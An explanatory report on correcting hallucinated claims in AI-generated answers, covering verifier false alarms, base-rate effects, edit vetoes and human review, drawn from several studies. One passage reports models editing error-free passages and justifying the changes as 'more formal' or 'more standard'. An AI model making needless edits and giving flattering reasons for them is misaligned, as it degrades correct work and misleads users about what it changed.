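Masimov and colleagues counted 49 wrong claims in 32 of the 1,920 answers, and conclude that correction reduced genuine errors to 1.7% of answers. This figure is too low because it includes only errors that the checker still flagged. A clinician also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing the models' verdicts, and found five wrong. Adjusted for how the researchers chose the sample, the error rate is 3.2% (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%), which would mean about 450 wrong claims among the 14,274 that the pipeline accepted. Even the low end of the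 interval gives 95, about twice the number that the researchers counted. Correction clearly removed many of the errors that the checker could detect, but probably far more than 1.7% of answers still contained an error.

A single run caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 known wrong claims, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Masimov and colleagues recommend running the check three times, which costs only a few cents per question. Each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, though, so a claim that one run appeared to miss may not have been in that run's answer. Checking one fixed answer three times might therefore help less. More checks also produce more false alarms. Of the distinct claims flagged in all four retrieval settings, 56% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one.

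### The same corrector on better text

In the RAGTruth answers chosen for repair, 17% of the claims were unsupported. The same verifier's flags would be correct much less often on better text, because it would have fewer errors to find and more supported claims to flag by mistake.

Suppose 2% of claims are unsupported. Out of 1,000 claims, 20 are unsupported, and the verifier flags 17 of them. It also flags 27% of the 980 supported claims, which is 266. Only 17 of its 283 flags, or 6%, are right.

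The next table adds what might happen after a flag, using rates from the cardiology audit. In that audit, the editor fixed 38 of 59 wrong claims and introduced errors into 15 of 75 correct claims that had been wrongly flagged. Multiplying these rates by the RAGTruth verifier's rates gives *r* = 0.55 and *d* = 0.054. These values are only illustrative because the two studies used different models and texts.

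| Unsupported claims | Flags that are right | Errors fixed per 1,000 claims | Errors added per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.4% | 40% | 96 | 45 |
| 10% | 26% | 55 | 49 |
| 5% | 14% | 28 | 51 |
| 2% | 6% | 11 | 53 |
| 1% | 3% | 6 | 54 |

This imaginary corrector improves the text when more than about 9% of the claims are unsupported, and makes it worse when fewer are. Flagging fewer claims would not solve the problem. At the strictest setting that Mulakkayala and colleagues tried, the verifier flagged only claims with a support probability below 0.1, but it still flagged 19% of the supported claims. If 2% of the claims were unsupported, about 8% of its flags would be right.

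### How often do current models write unsupported claims?

When a good model has the right documents, probably at most a few percent of its claims are unsupported. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested systems that answer legal questions from retrieved passages. They used the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code, each with two retrieval methods. With GPT-5, 1.2% to 5.6% of claims were unsupported, and 8% to 36% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The small open model Llama-3.1-8B was much less reliable, with 4.6% to 17.9% of claims unsupported.

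GPT-5 dates from 2025, and comparable claim-level error counts for the newest models are hard to find. In Vectara's test, the newest models made errors in 6.5% to 19.2% of summaries. If each summary contained ten claims and errors occurred independently, this would correspond to errors in 0.7% to 2.1% of claims.

Rates of unsupported text are higher on harder tests. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% for grounding its responses in a supplied document, below the 74.2% of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI found that 4.5% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect in real ChatGPT use with web browsing and reasoning on. But that figure measures whether claims are true, not whether the sources support them, so the share of unsupported claims could be higher or lower.

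At these rates, a corrector like the one in the table would add more errors than it removed from the output of a leading model. It would still help Llama-3.1-8B in three of the four legal settings, where at least 9.5% of claims were unsupported. If 2% of claims were unsupported and the fix rate stayed the same, the corrector would have to damage fewer than about 1.1% of supported claims to reduce errors overall. If a fifth of false alarms turn into errors, the checker could wrongly flag at most 5.6% of supported claims, compared with 27% for the RAGTruth verifier. Even a checker that correctly judged 91% of supported claims and 91% of unsupported ones would break even only when about 3% of claims were unsupported.

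The remaining errors still matter, because one unsupported claim can spoil a legal answer, and up to a third of GPT-5's answers contained one. But correcting such text requires a checker with very few false alarms, or an editor that does little damage when given a false alarm.

### What else decides the outcome

**Whether the context contains the right fact.** An editor can replace a wrong detail only if it can find the right one. Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLFEC*, asked large models to correct Chinese professional texts into which they had inserted errors. For factual errors, three models had an average F1 score of 21 when they worked from memory and 51 when they could search for evidence. (This leaves out a fourth model, DeepSeek-V3.2, because its result for this test without search repeats its figures from a different test, apparently by mistake.)

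Missing evidence can also lead an editor to weaken correct text. In the cardiology audit, 18 of the distinct flagged claims were correct according to an outside source but had no direct counterpart in the guidelines, and the editor weakened 11 of them. This may be the right result for an editor that has to stay faithful to one source, but it makes the text less useful to a reader who wants medical advice.

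Whether correction removes an error depends partly on how localised the error is. A wrong name or number often has a counterpart in the source, so the editor can replace it and leave the rest of the text alone. For example, one RAGTruth answer referred to the "Default browser section" instead of the "Web browser section" named in the source, and the rewrite changed only that name.

Errors in current models' output are often isolated, which favours small edits. In the best system that Das and colleagues tested on the civil code, only 14 of 168 answers contained an unsupported claim, and 11 of those contained just one. Overlapping errors are harder to correct. Kai and colleagues describe a medical text with a typing error in the word "urethritis". Models corrected only the spelling, although the symptoms in the text pointed to vaginitis.

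**An editor can add errors when it corrects pieces of text in isolation.** In *Rewrite, Then Veto*, Fonseca Cacho (2026) studied how to correct text that software had extracted from scans of old newspapers and books. In one experiment, the language model Qwen3-8B received the exact location of every error, with about 300 characters of context on either side, and wrote a replacement for each. The error rate rose from 2.75% of characters to 5.62%. When the same model rewrote whole passages without knowing where the errors were, the rate fell to 2.47%.

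Knowing where the errors were didn't help because the model handled fragments badly. Only 331 of its replacements for the 13,167 marked errors matched the reference. For many of the errors it repeated the faulty text or wrote something unusable, and in 970 cases it repeated the faulty text and then continued into the words that followed. A larger model might do better, but this result is a reason not to send an editor only the flagged words.

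Correcting each type of error separately can also make edits less accurate. Kai and colleagues compared a single pass that corrected both language and facts with a separate pass for each. Across four large models, both methods found about 65% of the errors. But an average of 49% of the edits were right with one pass and only 37% with two, since every pass is another chance to change good text. Editing sentences separately also makes the text less coherent, as happened with the clinical summaries.

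Models told to correct a text tend to change something even when it has no errors. When DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected in two passes, it made 1.15 edits per 100 characters on error-free passages, compared with 0.72 on passages full of inserted errors. Kai and colleagues report that models often justified edits to error-free passages by calling the new wording "more formal" or "more standard". Making the model list its planned checks before editing lowered DeepSeek's rate to 0.39. GLM-4.7 had the lowest rate of any model, 0.15, under the same procedure.

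Errors are rarely spread evenly through text, so correction can still help where they cluster. Das and colleagues found that questions with a false premise were especially likely to produce unsupported claims. A legal service could send only the answers to such questions to its corrector, which would raise *w* without changing the corrector.

### Leaving text alone by default

The detector in the RAGTruth study already protected most clean answers, because the pipeline edited only answers that the detector had flagged. Of the 1,757 clean answers in the whole test set, the detector passed 1,581. The pipeline edited 147 of the remaining 176, which is 83.5% of the clean answers it received but only 8.4% of all clean answers. The detector also passed 203 of the 943 faulty answers, so these went uncorrected.

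The system in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* is even more cautious. Two models rate how strongly the evidence contradicts each claim, from 0 to 1, and the system edits a claim only if the average is above 0.5. In a test on 100 news summaries, 43 faithful and 57 with a small inserted error, the system left all 43 faithful summaries unchanged.

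The system also left most of the errors in place. On the faulty summaries, the average probability an entailment model gave to a contradiction with the correct version fell only from 72% to 69%. When the researchers used Llama-3.3-70B to extract the claims and write the corrections, the system made no edits, so it added no errors but also removed none. The overall scores were almost the same.

Three human raters reported a clear improvement in the factual reliability of 50 summaries, from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. This is hard to reconcile with the small number of edits. If one summary in ten had changed, the changed summaries would have had to gain 3.6 points on average, out of a possible 4.

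### Vetoing individual edits

Fonseca Cacho proposes a less drastic method, which lets the editor rewrite freely and then undoes its bad changes.

1. A language model rewrites the whole passage.
2. Software lines up the rewrite with the original, character by character, and groups the differences into separate edits.
3. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters estimates the probability that each edit helps. It learned this from edits to passages with known correct versions.
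4. The software keeps edits above a threshold of about 0.5 and restores the original text everywhere else.

If the small model rejects every edit, the original text stays unchanged. Every character in the final text comes from either the original or the rewrite.

The veto improved the output of all five language models in the main test. For Qwen2.5-72B, it lowered the error rate from 1.49% to 1.06% of characters; the rate without any correction was 2.26%. The veto also lowered the ratio of passages that correction made worse to passages that it improved.

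Fonseca Cacho then applied the veto to the published results of four teams in a competition on the same texts. It lowered the error rate for three teams but raised the winner's from 0.50% to 0.65%. The base-rate effect explains the increase here too, with edits in place of claims. When nearly all of an editor's changes are right, most of those an imperfect veto rejects are right too. The veto's threshold was set using weaker editors, so anyone who switches to a better editor should set it again.

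These studies don't show that the same veto would work for unsupported claims. A scanning error is usually visible in the text itself, as a misspelled or impossible word, but an unsupported claim can look normal. A veto for factual edits would have to check them against the source, so it would share the weaknesses of other checkers, including their tendency to favor copied text.

### Checks for new names and numbers

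Mulakkayala and colleagues rejected any rewrite that contained a number, date or name missing from the source, and reran the verifier on the result. The rewriting model proposed 1,686 rewrites, of which 913 (54%) passed. The paper doesn't report the two tests separately, so the share that failed because of a new number, date or name is unknown. Even after this filtering, rewriting left more judged errors than the other repairs.

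The check is easy to run, but it misses details taken from the source and put in the wrong place, such as the BiPAP machine in the hospital example. The sentence about the menu would also pass.

A stricter version would compare each number with the passage about the same subject. Masimov and colleagues think that comparing numbers and recommendation strength would have caught four of the five errors the clinician found among accepted claims. Two of those gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Another changed a Class IIa recommendation to the stronger Class I. Both labels occur throughout the guidelines, so only a comparison with the right passage could reveal the mistake.

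### Where human review pays

Asking people to approve every edit is practical only if the checker is precise. The cardiology checker has 47% precision, so a reviewer reads about two flagged claims to find one real error. The RAGTruth verifier's precision is 6% on text with 2% unsupported claims, which means reading about 16 flagged claims per real error.

A second model can narrow down the flagged claims. Masimov and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same passages and asked it to judge all 606 flagged claims. It marked 383 as wrong, and 234 of those were true hallucinations. Acting only on claims that both models flagged would have raised precision from 47% to 61%, but would have missed 18% of the true hallucinations that the first checker found. It would also have prevented some new errors, because GPT-5.4 would not have flagged 45.5% of the claims that correction made wrong.

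Disagreement between checkers also helps find missed errors. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of 300 claims that the first checker had accepted, and a clinician found that three of the 11 were wrong. The clinician also checked 89 of the undisputed claims and found two wrong. If these rates hold for all the accepted claims, a clinician could find about a third of the missed errors by reading fewer than 4% of the claims. This estimate is based on only five errors and one clinician's judgment, so a hospital would need to repeat the exercise on its own records before deciding how many claims to leave unread.
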